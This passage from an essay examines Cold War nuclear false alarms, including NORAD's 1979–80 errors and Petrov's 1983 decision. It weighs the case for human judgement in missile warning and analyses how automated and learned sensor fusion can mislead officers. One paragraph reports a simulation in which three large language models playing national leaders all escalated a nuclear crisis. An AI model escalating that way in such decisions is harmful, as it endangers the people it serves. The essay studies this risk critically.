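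Within minutes all the posts had concluded that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons:

- The sensors had not detected any missiles.
- The numbers on the displays did not follow the sequence of a plausible attack.
- Different posts were receiving different numbers.

The fault was in equipment that prepared NORAD's messages to the other posts. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. Investigators concluded that a failed chip had randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own analysis was correct, but its officers could not see what the equipment was sending. SAC's phone call revealed a contradiction that neither post could have found from its NORAD-supplied display alone.

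The officers had more trouble ending the alert than recognising the error. The duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, and this set off further precautions. Hart and Goldwater found "an air of confusion" after the posts had identified the data as false. They asked whether the same controllers could have handled a real attack that began with similar stray data.

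NORAD reproduced the error on 6 June while running its equipment in the same configuration. SAC and the Pentagon again received false reports. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that officers kept the response below the level of a threat assessment conference. According to the National Security Archive, Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again in tests. He warned that an unrelated fault might someday cause another false alert.

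### What the forces had already done

Parts of the American forces were already moving by the time officers rejected these alarms. The table includes a March 1980 conference about real Soviet missiles fired in a training exercise.

| Event | Time to reject the threat | Precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Under six minutes | Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, without the president |
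| March 1980 | Five minutes for the conference | SAC changed its readiness, and the president's airborne command post began to roll |
| 3 June 1980 | Within minutes | Bomber and tanker crews started engines, the president's airborne command post taxied into position, and Pacific Command's took off |
| 6 June 1980 | Within minutes | Some SAC crews started engines |

Sources disagree about whether nuclear forces went on higher alert in November 1979. Brown told Carter that they had not and that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated. The Union of Concerned Scientists says missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown had better access to the facts, but he had reason to reassure the president.

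SAC could easily reverse its precautions. Starting a bomber's engines helps it escape an attack, but the crew can shut them down again and needs a separate order to attack. SAC's controller could therefore take useful steps before anyone knew whether the alarm was real. Reversing a step still took coordination. On 3 June, Pacific Command's plane took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, and it stayed in the air for several hours.

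Even a precaution as mild as starting engines could alarm the other side. After the November incident, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980 journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might respond to an American alert and start a chain reaction. The National Security Archive reports that one official would not rule it out, and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

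### Whether the posts were separate witnesses

One objection to these conferences is that people looking at the same bad display cannot independently confirm an attack. If NORAD sends one false picture to three posts and the officers have no other information, the second and third reports add nothing to the first. The phone call might make matters worse, because each officer hears the others agree.

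The November 1979 false alarm is the best test of this objection, because every post received a convincing simulation from the same source. The officers still found the error within about a minute because they had separate data lines. Distance between the posts would not have helped if NORAD's display had been their only evidence. The objection is therefore right about shared displays, but the American posts shared only some of their data.

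The displays disagreed in June 1980 only because the chip failed at random. If it had sent the same plausible numbers to every post, officers would have lost two of their three reasons for doubt. They would still have had the sensor data, and NORAD would still have told callers that it had no sign of a launch, so separate evidence was a more reliable protection than the chance that an error would look strange.

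Questioning a sensor site directly helps when the fault lies between the site and the person asking. It helps less when the sensor itself has misread something, as at Mount Hebo, where the useful evidence came from other radars and the passage of time. It also can't show that a real missile is harmless. In March 1980, radar tracks of the Soviet missiles gave a possible impact area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A White House memo published by the National Security Archive records that the conference ended when officers determined that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

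The posts also had different duties. NORAD assessed whether an attack was under way, while SAC had to protect its bombers and prepare to respond. SAC therefore had a reason to act on weak evidence, while NORAD could keep checking because it had no bombers to protect. Hart and Goldwater found that nobody they consulted wanted to combine the two jobs, because one command would then have to do both under extreme pressure. They recommended keeping the jobs separate, but admitted that the question had received little formal study. The events of June 1980 fit their view, though they do not show that a single command would have done worse.

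The repairs after June strengthened some of these checks. NORAD installed a display of what it was sending to the other posts and removed missile counts from the line-test message. Before June, SAC's duty officer was instructed to alert the bomber and tanker force on any sign of attack. Under the new instructions, he would first compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data in most conditions. This reduced unnecessary alerts but took time that the bombers might need in a real attack.

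Brown took the alarms as evidence that "human safeguards" worked. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan thought officials were too ready to blame a chip or a tape and to ignore flaws in the wider system. He also argued that a false alarm could have had a worse outcome if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. Both views fit the record. People caught the errors, but they had working sensors to consult and no crisis that made an attack seem likely.

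### When there is less time

The November alarm took up to six minutes to reject, but Odom thought he had only four or five minutes left when he joined the Mount Hebo call. A conference that is fast enough for a missile launched from central Russia may finish too late for one launched from a nearby submarine. Short-range missiles in a regional war leave even less time, and STRATCOM's procedures for them call for issuing the warning before much of the checking is done.

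STRATCOM calls this preference for speed over certainty "assured" warning. As Hayes describes the procedure in SI 534-16, the crew that detects a launch opens a voice call named a First Detect First Report conference. The crew members say whether there are one or several missiles and name the country nearest the launch, then poll the other posts to check that they have heard. If a post does not answer, the caller says "Nothing heard" and goes on to the next.

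Forces in the region hear this report at the same time as the Missile Warning Center, which must decide whether the event is real. The centre then gives a summary that includes the worst case and identifies any information it knows to be false. If the centre can't join the call, the crew that raised the alarm has to give the summary itself, and the forces lose their second assessment even if many people are on the call.

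Computer messages have a separate safeguard. In peacetime, an operator must take two actions to send each missile report, a rule STRATCOM calls two-action release. One operator can take both actions, for example by pressing the release button twice. The rule can keep an accidental press from sending a report, but an operator who has mistaken a harmless event for a missile can press the button again. Dropping the second action in a crisis saves a moment but makes it easier to send a report by accident.

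A crew that sends a false report must immediately cancel it by computer message and voice. The crew can also shut off its outgoing data to stop a faulty system from sending more errors. Both measures limit the damage after a warning has gone out. This may be acceptable if troops have taken shelter unnecessarily, but the measures offer little protection if someone has already fired a missile in response.

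## The 1983 Soviet false alarm and the argument from human judgement

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of Serpukhov-15, a command centre south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's warning satellites. Shortly after midnight its computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov correctly judged the alarm false. In the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers at several posts found the error by comparing data, but most accounts of the Soviet alarm credit Petrov alone, which is why analysts who want people to interpret nuclear warnings so often cite it.

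Almost everything historians know about that night comes from Petrov's interviews and from the memoirs and histories of former Soviet officers. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives the fullest reconstruction, drawing on the journalist David Hoffman's interview with Petrov, Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, and the 1993 memoirs of General Yury Votintsev, Petrov's commander. Podvig warns that documents about Soviet nuclear accidents are virtually nonexistent, so the exact words and timings reported come from memory.

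### What the satellites reported

The satellite system, called Oko, had formally entered service only nine months earlier. Its satellites took turns watching the American missile fields from elongated orbits. As Forden and colleagues explain, Soviet radars could give at most about 15 minutes' warning, and the satellites were supposed to extend this to about 30.

The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 kilometres up. It viewed the missile fields at a shallow angle, along the edge of the Earth, so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight reflected from below. Forden and colleagues calculated that when the siren sounded, the satellite, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun were in a straight line, in that order. High clouds over Malmstrom, with little air above them to absorb the light, could have acted as mirrors, and the computer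 would have counted new launches as one cloud after another reflected the sunlight. This explanation is inferred from the geometry, but it fits the finding reportedly made by a Soviet commission that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting.

In BBC News' *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov said his screen showed the word "launch" and a reliability rating of "highest" for the alert. The siren sounded again a minute later, and after further alarms the message changed to "missile strike". The signal had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks. "We built the system to rule out the possibility of false alarms," he told TIME in 2015, in an interview copied in the AI Incident Database.

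Operators could view the picture from the satellite's sensors as well as the computer's output, and they found no missiles in the picture. The crew also tested the equipment and software and found no fault. Petrov therefore had an alert of the highest reliability, but the picture didn't support it.

The picture came from the same satellites as the alarm, so this was not dual phenomenology. It was still a useful check because the operators did not rely on the program that had misread the light. If the commission was right, the fault was in that program.

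Accounts often add that ground radar detected nothing. The Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015) attributes Petrov's decision partly to this, because he knew the radars were more reliable than the satellites. But according to WGBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017), Petrov reached his conclusion after five minutes, when missiles from Montana would still have been below the radars' horizon. Petrov told the BBC that he felt relief only after 23 minutes, when nothing had exploded.

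### What Petrov told his superiors

Accounts conflict on whether Petrov stayed silent or reported a malfunction. The BBC article first says that he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, then that he phoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. Two pages published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, also differ. *Russian systems show several missiles inbound from the United States* says that he kept the readings from his superiors, while *The Man Who Saved the World* says that he reported a false alarm. Forden and colleagues wrote in 2000 that he "took no action".

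The phone call has better support than the story that Petrov stayed silent. The BBC's detailed account of its interview with Petrov includes the call, and Podvig, relying on Hoffman's separate interview, also concludes that Petrov told the army command centre the alarm was false. The story of his silence may come from writers who confused not reporting an attack with not reporting anything. However, both interviews depend on Petrov's memory, and nobody has published a log of the call.

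Even if Petrov had said nothing, his superiors would probably have received the alarm. Podvig thinks the computer's alert travelled automatically through the whole chain of command to the General Staff, and that Petrov's assessment followed it. Forden and colleagues also infer from Petrov's account that the General Staff may have been phoning him for more information. If so, Petrov's superiors already had the alarm when he told them not to believe it, contrary to the popular image of one officer holding it back.

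The alert apparently didn't need Petrov's approval to reach Moscow. This also complicates his status as the model of a "human in the loop", a person who must approve a given step before a system can take it.

### His reasons

Petrov gave several reasons over the years. The table groups them by what they were based on.

| Reason | What it rested on | How much it was worth at the time |
|---|---|---|
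| Five missiles were too few for a first strike | Knowledge of the world, applied to the computer's count | A lot once the count had stopped at five, but little at the first siren |
| The United States was unlikely to attack out of the blue | Knowledge of the world | Something, though relations were very tense |
| The system was new and gave false alarms | Knowledge of the equipment | A reason to doubt any alarm, including a real one |
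| The alert had passed its checks suspiciously well | Knowledge of the equipment | Uncertain, since a real launch should pass them too |
| The operators saw no missiles | Sensor data from the same satellites | A lot against a software error |
| Ground radar had not confirmed a launch | Sensor data from a different kind of sensor | Almost nothing in the first minutes |
| He refused to be the cause of a world war | Moral conviction | Not evidence about the alarm |

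According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, Petrov later called the small number of missiles his main reason for judging the alarm false. The computer's message became more serious as the count rose, but Petrov expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles.

Suppose that only 1 in 100 real attacks would show as few as five missiles, while half of all false alarms would. A count of five would then cut the odds of an attack fiftyfold. The sensors supplied the count, but interpreting it depended on assumptions about how the United States would fight, which could have been mistaken or out of date. In 1995, a lone Norwegian rocket worried Russian officers because it could have been the opening of a larger attack.

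Even with all these reasons, Petrov put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50. At even odds, the choice depends on which error would be worse. Petrov told the BBC he knew that nobody would be able to correct his mistake. WGBH reports that he always described the decision as more gut feeling than logic, and quotes him as saying, "I told myself I won't be the cause of World War III." His decision to reject the system's warning was partly a judgement about evidence and partly a choice about which mistake to risk.

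### The argument built on the case

Elsa Kania drew a lesson for artificial intelligence from the false alarm in CNAS's *The critical human element in the machine age of warfare* (2017). She described Petrov's decision as remarkable and "based on a guess and gut instinct", and said that another officer who simply trusted the system might have brought about a nuclear war. She accepted that machine learning could help armed forces handle large amounts of data, but thought they should remember from the case that complex systems will probably fail.

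Nazir and Imtiaz (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, make the argument most fully. They write that human judgement kept a computer error from leading to a nuclear exchange, and that governments should therefore keep people in the loop and protect the time between alert and action. Nathan Orlando, a political scientist, reaches a similar view in a 2026 article in *Survival*, which the Russian-language outlet RTVI summarised. He thinks that human doubt, fear and caution help keep deterrence stable, and that AI could analyse data and make systems more reliable but should not decide whether to launch.

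Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the London think tank Chatham House, uses the case more cautiously, as an example of a false positive. She thinks such an error would be especially dangerous if it came from a neural network whose reasoning nobody could explain. But she thinks AI in early warning could give leaders more time to decide, if governments understood the risks.

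Put together, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The machine was wrong.
2. A person saw that it was wrong.
3. A machine in his place would have passed the alarm on.
4. The alarm could have led to nuclear war.
5. Therefore, people must interpret nuclear warnings.

Nobody disputes the first premise, but it should be narrowed to the claim that one program misclassified sunlight. The picture from the same satellite gave the operators grounds for doubt, so a person with no machine except that program would have been much worse off than Petrov.

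The second premise is true if it means that Petrov recognised a false alarm, but not if it means that he knew the cause, which investigators worked out later. His crew's tests that night had found nothing wrong, and he rejected the alarm without being able to explain it. An officer who needed to identify the fault first could not have rejected the alarm.

Kania describes Petrov's decision as a guess. If it was, he was lucky, and luck is a poor reason to rely on other officers. If he reasoned well, an engineer could write some of his reasons into a program, for instance by having it flag any attack that looks too small. The best reply is that an engineer has to think of such a rule beforehand, whereas Petrov could use whatever he knew. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) support this reply in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, where they note that automation is often brittle and lacks people's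 flexibility to respond to events in context, and that software built on fixed rules often performs poorly in situations its designers didn't expect.

That makes the third premise plausible for the software of 1983, which did pass the alarm on, but doesn't establish it for every possible machine. Nazir and Imtiaz offer newer evidence, a 2026 simulation in which three large language models played national leaders in a nuclear crisis. All three escalated under pressure, and none chose to back down. Orlando cites an earlier study with similar results. Those models chose what a country should do, however, while Petrov had to judge whether an alarm was real. The simulations are a reason to keep language models away from launch decisions, but they don't measure how well a program would recognise a false alarm.

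Nazir and Imtiaz have a better argument about understanding. Petrov could doubt his computer because he knew how the satellite system worked and that it could fail. An official who receives a 94 per cent probability of attack from a model whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct has much less basis for doubting it. But this argument depends on what the official knows, and an official without that knowledge would add little as a check on the system.

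### Whether the alarm could have started a war

The fourth premise is the most contested. Orlando says that Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch. Nazir and Imtiaz call retaliation "almost certain", closely following the wording of the BBC article they link to. Neither the BBC nor the later authors cite a Soviet plan or order to support this.

Podvig disagrees, because he thinks Soviet forces did not plan to launch on warning alone. In the late 1960s, he writes, Soviet leaders considered such a policy and rejected it in favour of riding out an attack and then retaliating. American missiles of the 1970s were too inaccurate to destroy most Soviet silos, and Soviet radars could not detect an attack early enough to leave much time for a decision. As Podvig reconstructs the procedure, an alarm from Serpukhov-15 would have had to pass through several further steps:

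1. The command centres of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces would normally assess it, although some alarms went up automatically.
2. The General Staff's duty officer would validate it and call the political and military leaders into a conference.
3. If the leaders agreed, they would send a "preliminary command", which switched on the links that could carry a launch order. Without it, the forces were physically unable to carry out such an order.
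4. The General Staff would wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. The leaders could then order a launch, or decide not to.

By 1983 the Soviet Union was preparing to fire while an attack was still arriving, but Podvig says firing also depended on detecting the first explosions. He concludes that even without Petrov, the other command centres would probably have recognised the alarm as false, and that the danger of the incident is "somewhat exaggerated".

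Earlier Soviet alarms fit his view. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official. The computer sent out a false report of a missile attack from China, which reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed missiles would have landed. In March 1979 a computer processed the path of an American missile, used for calibration, as a real attack. Neither alarm led anyone to begin the launch procedure.

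Other former Soviet officers describe a system more ready to launch. General Matvei Burlakov, who had commanded Soviet forces in Germany, said in a 2005 interview that the plan was to strike first with nuclear weapons when tension began to rise. Maloney (2015), in *Dangerously Straining the System*, quotes him as adding that the Soviet foreign minister "may have said one thing, but the military had other ideas". General Ivan Yesin, who handled medium-range missiles at the headquarters of the rocket forces in 1983, recalled in an interview for Flashback Television's *1983 The Brink of Apocalypse* that leaders took at least three or four minutes to decide on a launch in exercises, and that missile officers feared the leaders would take too long. Asked what the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, would have done in a surprise attack, Yesin imagined him sending the order after hearing of the launch,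 though he said he was speculating.

Soviet leaders were also unusually ready to believe in an attack. Documents released by the National Security Archive (2018) show that from 1981 the KGB's main task was not to miss Western preparations for a nuclear strike, and that senior Soviet figures feared, to varying degrees, that NATO exercises in autumn 1983 might hide one.

Podvig's account is still the strongest on the narrow question of a launch on satellite data alone. He describes a specific procedure and cites alarms that reached the General Staff without triggering it. Burlakov was talking about striking first in a growing crisis, not responding to a sudden alarm, and Yesin mostly described the NATO exercise that November. But Podvig's evidence also consists largely of interviews and memoirs, and frightened leaders might not have followed the procedure. In 2000, he and two co-authors called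 the incident "all but disastrous" and found the launch arrangements of the time unclear.

Even on his account, the alarm could have done harm without a Soviet launch on warning. A preliminary command would have brought the forces closer to firing and authorised a reserve command post to order a launch if it detected nuclear explosions and lost touch with the leadership. If American intelligence had noticed these preparations, the United States might have raised its own alert, which the Soviet leaders could have taken as confirmation of an attack. The evidence therefore supports a weak form of the fourth premise, that the alarm could have contributed to a war, but not the claim that it would almost certainly have caused one.

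### Rules and other officers

Writers often say that Petrov disobeyed instructions. The BBC calls his decision a breach of his instructions, and Messmer says he received a reprimand for not following protocol. Petrov told the BBC that the reprimand was for mistakes in the logbook, not for his decision. Forden and colleagues report that he believed the investigators wanted to blame human error for the faults of a system that had gone into service too early.

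Petrov seems to have broken one rule while doing his duty under another. By his account, the protocol required the duty officer to rely on the computer's readings and treat the visual operators as a support service, but it also left the decision to him. Forden and colleagues describe his centre's task as validating the satellites' warnings. An officer whose job is to validate alarms must be allowed to reject some, and Petrov said, "That was my job."

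If Petrov prevented a disaster by disobeying orders, a government could copy the case only by encouraging officers to ignore theirs, which no nuclear force could safely do. If he was using authority that his post gave him, a government can keep that authority in the rules and train people to use it.

Petrov doubted that his colleagues would have done the same. He said he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that the others were professional soldiers "taught to give and obey orders". Kania's argument depends on a similar contrast. But Podvig found that Soviet operators widely regarded the warning system as unreliable and tended to treat ambiguous signals as malfunctions. He also describes a technical fault in the mid-1970s that sent the rocket forces' command centres an order to go on combat alert. Only one of about thirty centres obeyed, and the rest recognised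 the order as a mistake.

This suggests that scepticism was common, though an order to raise an alert isn't the same as a report of incoming missiles. But one centre did obey, and a check that depends on each officer's temperament will sometimes fail.

The American false alarms of 1980 give mixed support to the argument from human judgement. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a post on Podvig's website, describes an earlier failure on 28 May. For about six seconds, Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles, and the display at Fort Ritchie briefly showed 9,000. Officers apparently dismissed both readings without starting a conference. A few days later, officers at the same posts followed their checklists even though their direct sensor data showed no attack. On 6 June, although officers already knew that the equipment was producing false messages,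 Strategic Air Command kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the conference had ended. The post concludes that a human in the loop guarantees nothing, and suggests that it might have helped if the checklists had let officers declare that they didn't trust the system.

### One remembered success

Petrov's decision is one correct answer to one alarm, which is little evidence of how reliable officers are. An officer who correctly rejects 90 per cent of false alarms would have got this alarm right with probability 0.9, and one who tosses a coin would have done so with probability 0.5. Petrov's success is therefore only 1.8 times as likely from the reliable officer as from the one tossing a coin.

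Even this overstates the evidence, because people tend to hear only about successes. If an officer had confirmed a false alarm and started a war, few historians might have survived to record it. If a higher command centre had rejected his confirmation, the incident would probably have looked routine. If only correct decisions become famous, a famous correct decision doesn't help distinguish a reliable officer from a lucky one. Petrov's story nearly disappeared too. He kept silent for ten years, and he said he would have forgotten the night "like a bad dream" if Votintsev had not made it public.

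Defenders of the argument can reply that they don't need a success rate. One case proves that a person can catch a false alarm that a program has rated as highly reliable, and when an error could start a nuclear war, even an imperfect extra check may be worth having. This reply is sound, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the original one, namely that a warning system should include someone with the knowledge, time and authority to reject its output. It doesn't follow that people must do all the interpreting, or that they will usually do it well.

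Nazir and Imtiaz come close to this narrower conclusion. They note that the system gave Petrov enough time to think, and they support a "default-to-delay" proposal, under which a warning system would automatically slow down when it received unusual data instead of speeding up the alert. They describe this as building into the system what Petrov did by instinct. If engineers can do that, part of what he contributed doesn't need a person. The delay would also use up minutes that leaders would need in a real attack.

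## What automated fusion does to separate sensor streams

In November 1979, American officers rejected a false attack warning because they could compare NORAD's display with data straight from the sensors. In 1983, Petrov's operators could compare the computer's alert with the satellite's picture. Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one track, classification or score, could make such comparisons easier or prevent them. Which it does depends on when the software combines the data and whether anyone can find out how it weighed them.

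### Three stages at which to combine sensors

Suppose a satellite detects a hot spot over a missile field and a radar later detects an object on a matching path. Software could combine the two sensors' data at any of three stages.

In raw-data fusion, one program receives the brightness of every infrared pixel and the strength of every radar echo and searches the combined data for missiles, so neither sensor reports a detection of its own.

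In feature fusion, each sensor's software first extracts a few measurements. The satellite's software might supply the plume's position, brightness and burn time, and the radar's might supply the object's range and speed. A single program then classifies the object from the combined measurements.

In verdict fusion, each sensor's software separately determines whether it has detected a missile, and a final step combines the results. American practice in the Cold War came close to this, with officers combining the results. *HALO* (2025), a safety design for driverless racing cars, includes an automated version. A neural network finds rival cars in data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, while a separate program filters the radar tracks. Only then does a statistical filter merge the detections, so an engineer can check each sensor's list separately.

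| Stage | What an officer can still inspect | What the officer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The final score, and recordings that few people could interpret within minutes | Any separate answer from the satellite or the radar |
| Features | Each sensor's measurements, such as a plume's brightness | Separate answers, unless the designers compute them as well |
| Verdicts | Each sensor's answer, and any disagreement between them | Weak signals that fell below one sensor's threshold |

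At every stage, the software must also determine whether the sensors have detected the same object. If it wrongly pairs a harmless launch with an unrelated echo, the two detections will falsely appear to confirm each other.

Combining data early preserves information that is lost when each sensor reports only yes or no. In the earlier threshold example, which used invented scores, harmless events average 0 and real attacks average 3, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose two independent sensors each produce such a score. If each sensor applies a threshold of 1.5 and the system requires both alarms, it raises false alarms for about 0.4 per cent of harmless events and misses 13 per cent of attacks. If the software instead adds the two scores and applies one threshold to the total, it can keep the same false-alarm rate and miss only 5 per cent of attacks.

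But the total doesn't show whether the sensors disagree. A real attack might score 3 on each sensor, for a total of 6. Sunlight on a cloud might score 6 on the satellite and 0 on the radar, which is also 6, so the program would treat the two cases the same. An officer who saw the separate scores would notice that the radar had detected nothing, and could ask whether the missiles should have been in its view yet.

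Designers of driverless cars often want fusion to mask a faulty sensor, because the car has to keep driving in fog. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) reviewed such methods in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* and found that they mask degraded data but don't, on their own, identify the faulty sensor or the cause. A warning officer needs that information to decide whether to phone a radar site or distrust a satellite. Possenti and colleagues also list several faults that can affect cameras, lidar and radar alike, such as wrong timestamps and lost data packets. These faults arise in the software that handles the data, so using sensors that rely on different physics doesn't protect against them.

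### Written rules and learned weights

An explicit fusion rule might confirm a launch if the radar track, traced backwards, begins within 50 kilometres of the hot spot the satellite detected. Another engineer can read that rule, work out when it would fail and change it. Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that missile warning relies on rule-based software of this general kind, which identifies launches and trajectories and passes them to human operators for validation. They add that planners of nuclear systems have historically preferred software whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable.

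In learned fusion, a program learns from training examples how to weigh data from different sensors. Training might set millions of internal numbers, few of which a reader could interpret individually. If the radar added little in the training examples, the program could learn to rely almost entirely on the satellite. Officers would then see an assessment that appeared to draw on both sensors but depended almost entirely on one. Engineers could discover this by blanking out the radar data and checking whether the score changed, but they would have to think to run that test.

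Whether anyone can predict a system's answer to an untried input matters more than whether the system is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. Mishra and Reiner contrast learned systems with deterministic ones, but a trained network can also be deterministic once its internal numbers stop changing. When written rules fail, as they did when Soviet software counted sunlight as missiles, investigators can look for the faulty rule and rewrite it. Retraining a network to fix one error, however, may change its answers to other inputs.

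### What the Pentagon has built and what it wants

By 2021, NORAD was using a fusion system called Pathfinder. According to Air Force Times' *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats* (2021), Pathfinder uses machine learning and can merge data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, said its regional sectors had previously passed data by phone. Mike Brown, then director of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology, said officers had about 12 minutes to decide if they thought an attack was coming over North American airspace, and that Pathfinder had cut minutes from that process.

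VanHerck's example was a gyrocopter, a very small aircraft, that landed in Washington in 2015 although no single system had recognised it. When NORAD ran that day's recorded data through Pathfinder, the aircraft was easy to detect. The test shows that merging data can reveal an object that separate systems missed. However, NORAD chose a day when it knew there was something to find, and VanHerck did not say how many harmless objects the software would flag on an ordinary day.

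The number of sensors also doesn't show how well they check each other. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), a study of driverless cars, recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions that the sensors cover instead of by counting them. Three hundred cameras, for example, could all fail in the same fog. Replacing phone calls with a merged picture may also remove a check between command posts. On 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command called NORAD and found that the two posts had different information. Two officers looking at the same merged picture could not discover such a difference by talking to each other.

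The Pentagon's newer project was still a request for proposals in September 2026. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, which set a deadline of 24 September, asked companies for AI software that would merge video, satellite imagery, radar data and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated account of space and missile threats. Several of its requirements would directly affect whether a person could check an alarm.

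| Requirement | What it could mean for checking an alarm |
|---|---|
| Data ready to display or search within five seconds of arrival, and ideally within two | More time to think, unless commanders use the saved time to act sooner |
| Confidence scores on alerts | Useful if the scores match the real error rates |
| Data provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from | A way to discover that two reports share a source |
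| Transparent reasoning | A way to find the step that went wrong |
| Alerts that can support human analysts or "automated workflows" | An alert could set off another program before anyone had examined it |

DIU set figures for speed and data volume, but none for false alarms or missed threats. It also wanted software that could find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". This is hard to reconcile with the demand for transparent reasoning, because an officer may be unable to check a pattern that no analyst could have found.

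No public evidence shows that Pathfinder or the Synthesis Engine is part of the strategic nuclear warning chain. Mishra and Reiner connect Pathfinder with warning of incoming nuclear weapons, but they cite the 2021 press report, whose only worked example is the gyrocopter. DIU's call does not mention nuclear warning, and *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the Synthesis Engine as a tool for missile defence, where crews have to decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors. The two projects are evidence of what the Pentagon wants from fusion, but they do not show how the Pentagon would use it to warn a president.

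Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told War on the Rocks in a 2026 interview that nuclear integration was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on uses such as planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Some nuclear work was continuing, including the use of AI in NC3 cybersecurity. Hays similarly found no explicit American decision to put AI into NC3's critical decision points, but reported that officials were exploring it for sensor integration.

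Mishra and Reiner think integration is gaining momentum. Their main evidence is a change in official language: a 2018 nuclear policy review did not mention AI, but in 2025 STRATCOM said it would use AI to speed up human decisions. Both views can be right, since official ambitions can grow while other projects take priority. Scharre and Depp's account is more direct evidence of present practice, though secret programmes could make it out of date.

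### Counting the same evidence twice

Fusion can mislead officers even without machine learning, if one sensor's report influences another's and the software treats the two as independent.

In this example, the two sensors from the earlier calculation each have a detection rate of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate of 0.001, and the prior odds of an attack are 1 to 1,000,000. The satellite gives an alarm. The system then directs the radar's search and lowers the radar's threshold in the search area to avoid missing a faint echo. The radar still detects 99 per cent of real attacks, but its false-alarm rate rises to 0.05 because it now reports noise and debris that it would normally filter out. The radar then gives an alarm too.

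Software that assumes independence uses the radar's usual false-alarm rate, so it repeats the earlier result of about 49.5 per cent. The correct calculation uses the rate that applied during the search:

True odds = (1 / 1,000,000) × (0.99 / 0.001) × (0.99 / 0.05) ≈ 0.02

The true probability of an attack is therefore about 2 per cent. The software has overstated the odds fiftyfold, although both sensors worked as designed. It counted the satellite's alarm twice, once directly and again through the radar alarm, which the satellite's alarm had made more likely. Even if the lower threshold had let the radar detect every attack, the true probability would still have been about 2 per cent.

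In a crisis, with prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the software would report a 99.9 per cent probability that an alarm was real when the true probability was 95 per cent. About one such alarm in 20 would be false, not the one in 1,000 that the software's figure implies.

It is sensible to direct the radar to the right place, and to lower its threshold if a missed attack would be disastrous. But it is a mistake to treat the result as if the radar had searched without help. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) analyses a related problem in autonomous vehicles, where a simple safety layer checks the work of a learned one. If the safety layer also uses data from the learned layer, engineers can no longer assume that the safety layer is free of faults. The original safety guarantee still holds if the borrowed data come from functions independent of the one being checked. A radar that changes its threshold after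 a satellite alarm does not meet that condition when it is used to check the satellite.

Software can also count one report twice when it arrives by two routes. If an intelligence report describes the satellite's alarm and the software treats it as a second source with the same accuracy, it would again calculate a probability of about 49.5 per cent. The true probability would be about 0.1 per cent, because the second report adds no new evidence. The Synthesis Engine would take in both sensor feeds and intelligence reports, so its record of where data came from would be essential.

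### Training without attacks

One problem specific to learned fusion is that there is no real attack to train it on. DIU listed the ability to generate or use synthetic data (simulated examples) as an advantage for bidders.

A simulation reflects its designers' beliefs about how sensors fail. If they generate the satellite's errors separately from the radar's, a program trained on the results will learn that the errors are independent. It could then make the same fiftyfold mistake as the software in the calculation, but an engineer could not trace the mistake to a line of code. A program that learns what an attack looks like from simulations might also be especially easy to fool with another simulation. If it had received only the simulated data behind the November 1979 alarm, it might well have classified them as an attack because they resembled its training data.

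Even the false-alarm rate would be hard to establish. If a program handles n independent harmless events without a false alarm, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million such events. At 20 launches a shift, the top of the range that Hayes cites, and three shifts a day, collecting that many would take about 137 years. Recordings of glare and other background signals would speed up testing, but they might include very few alignments like the rare one in 1983. Testers would have to estimate the rate of missed attacks entirely from tests and simulations.

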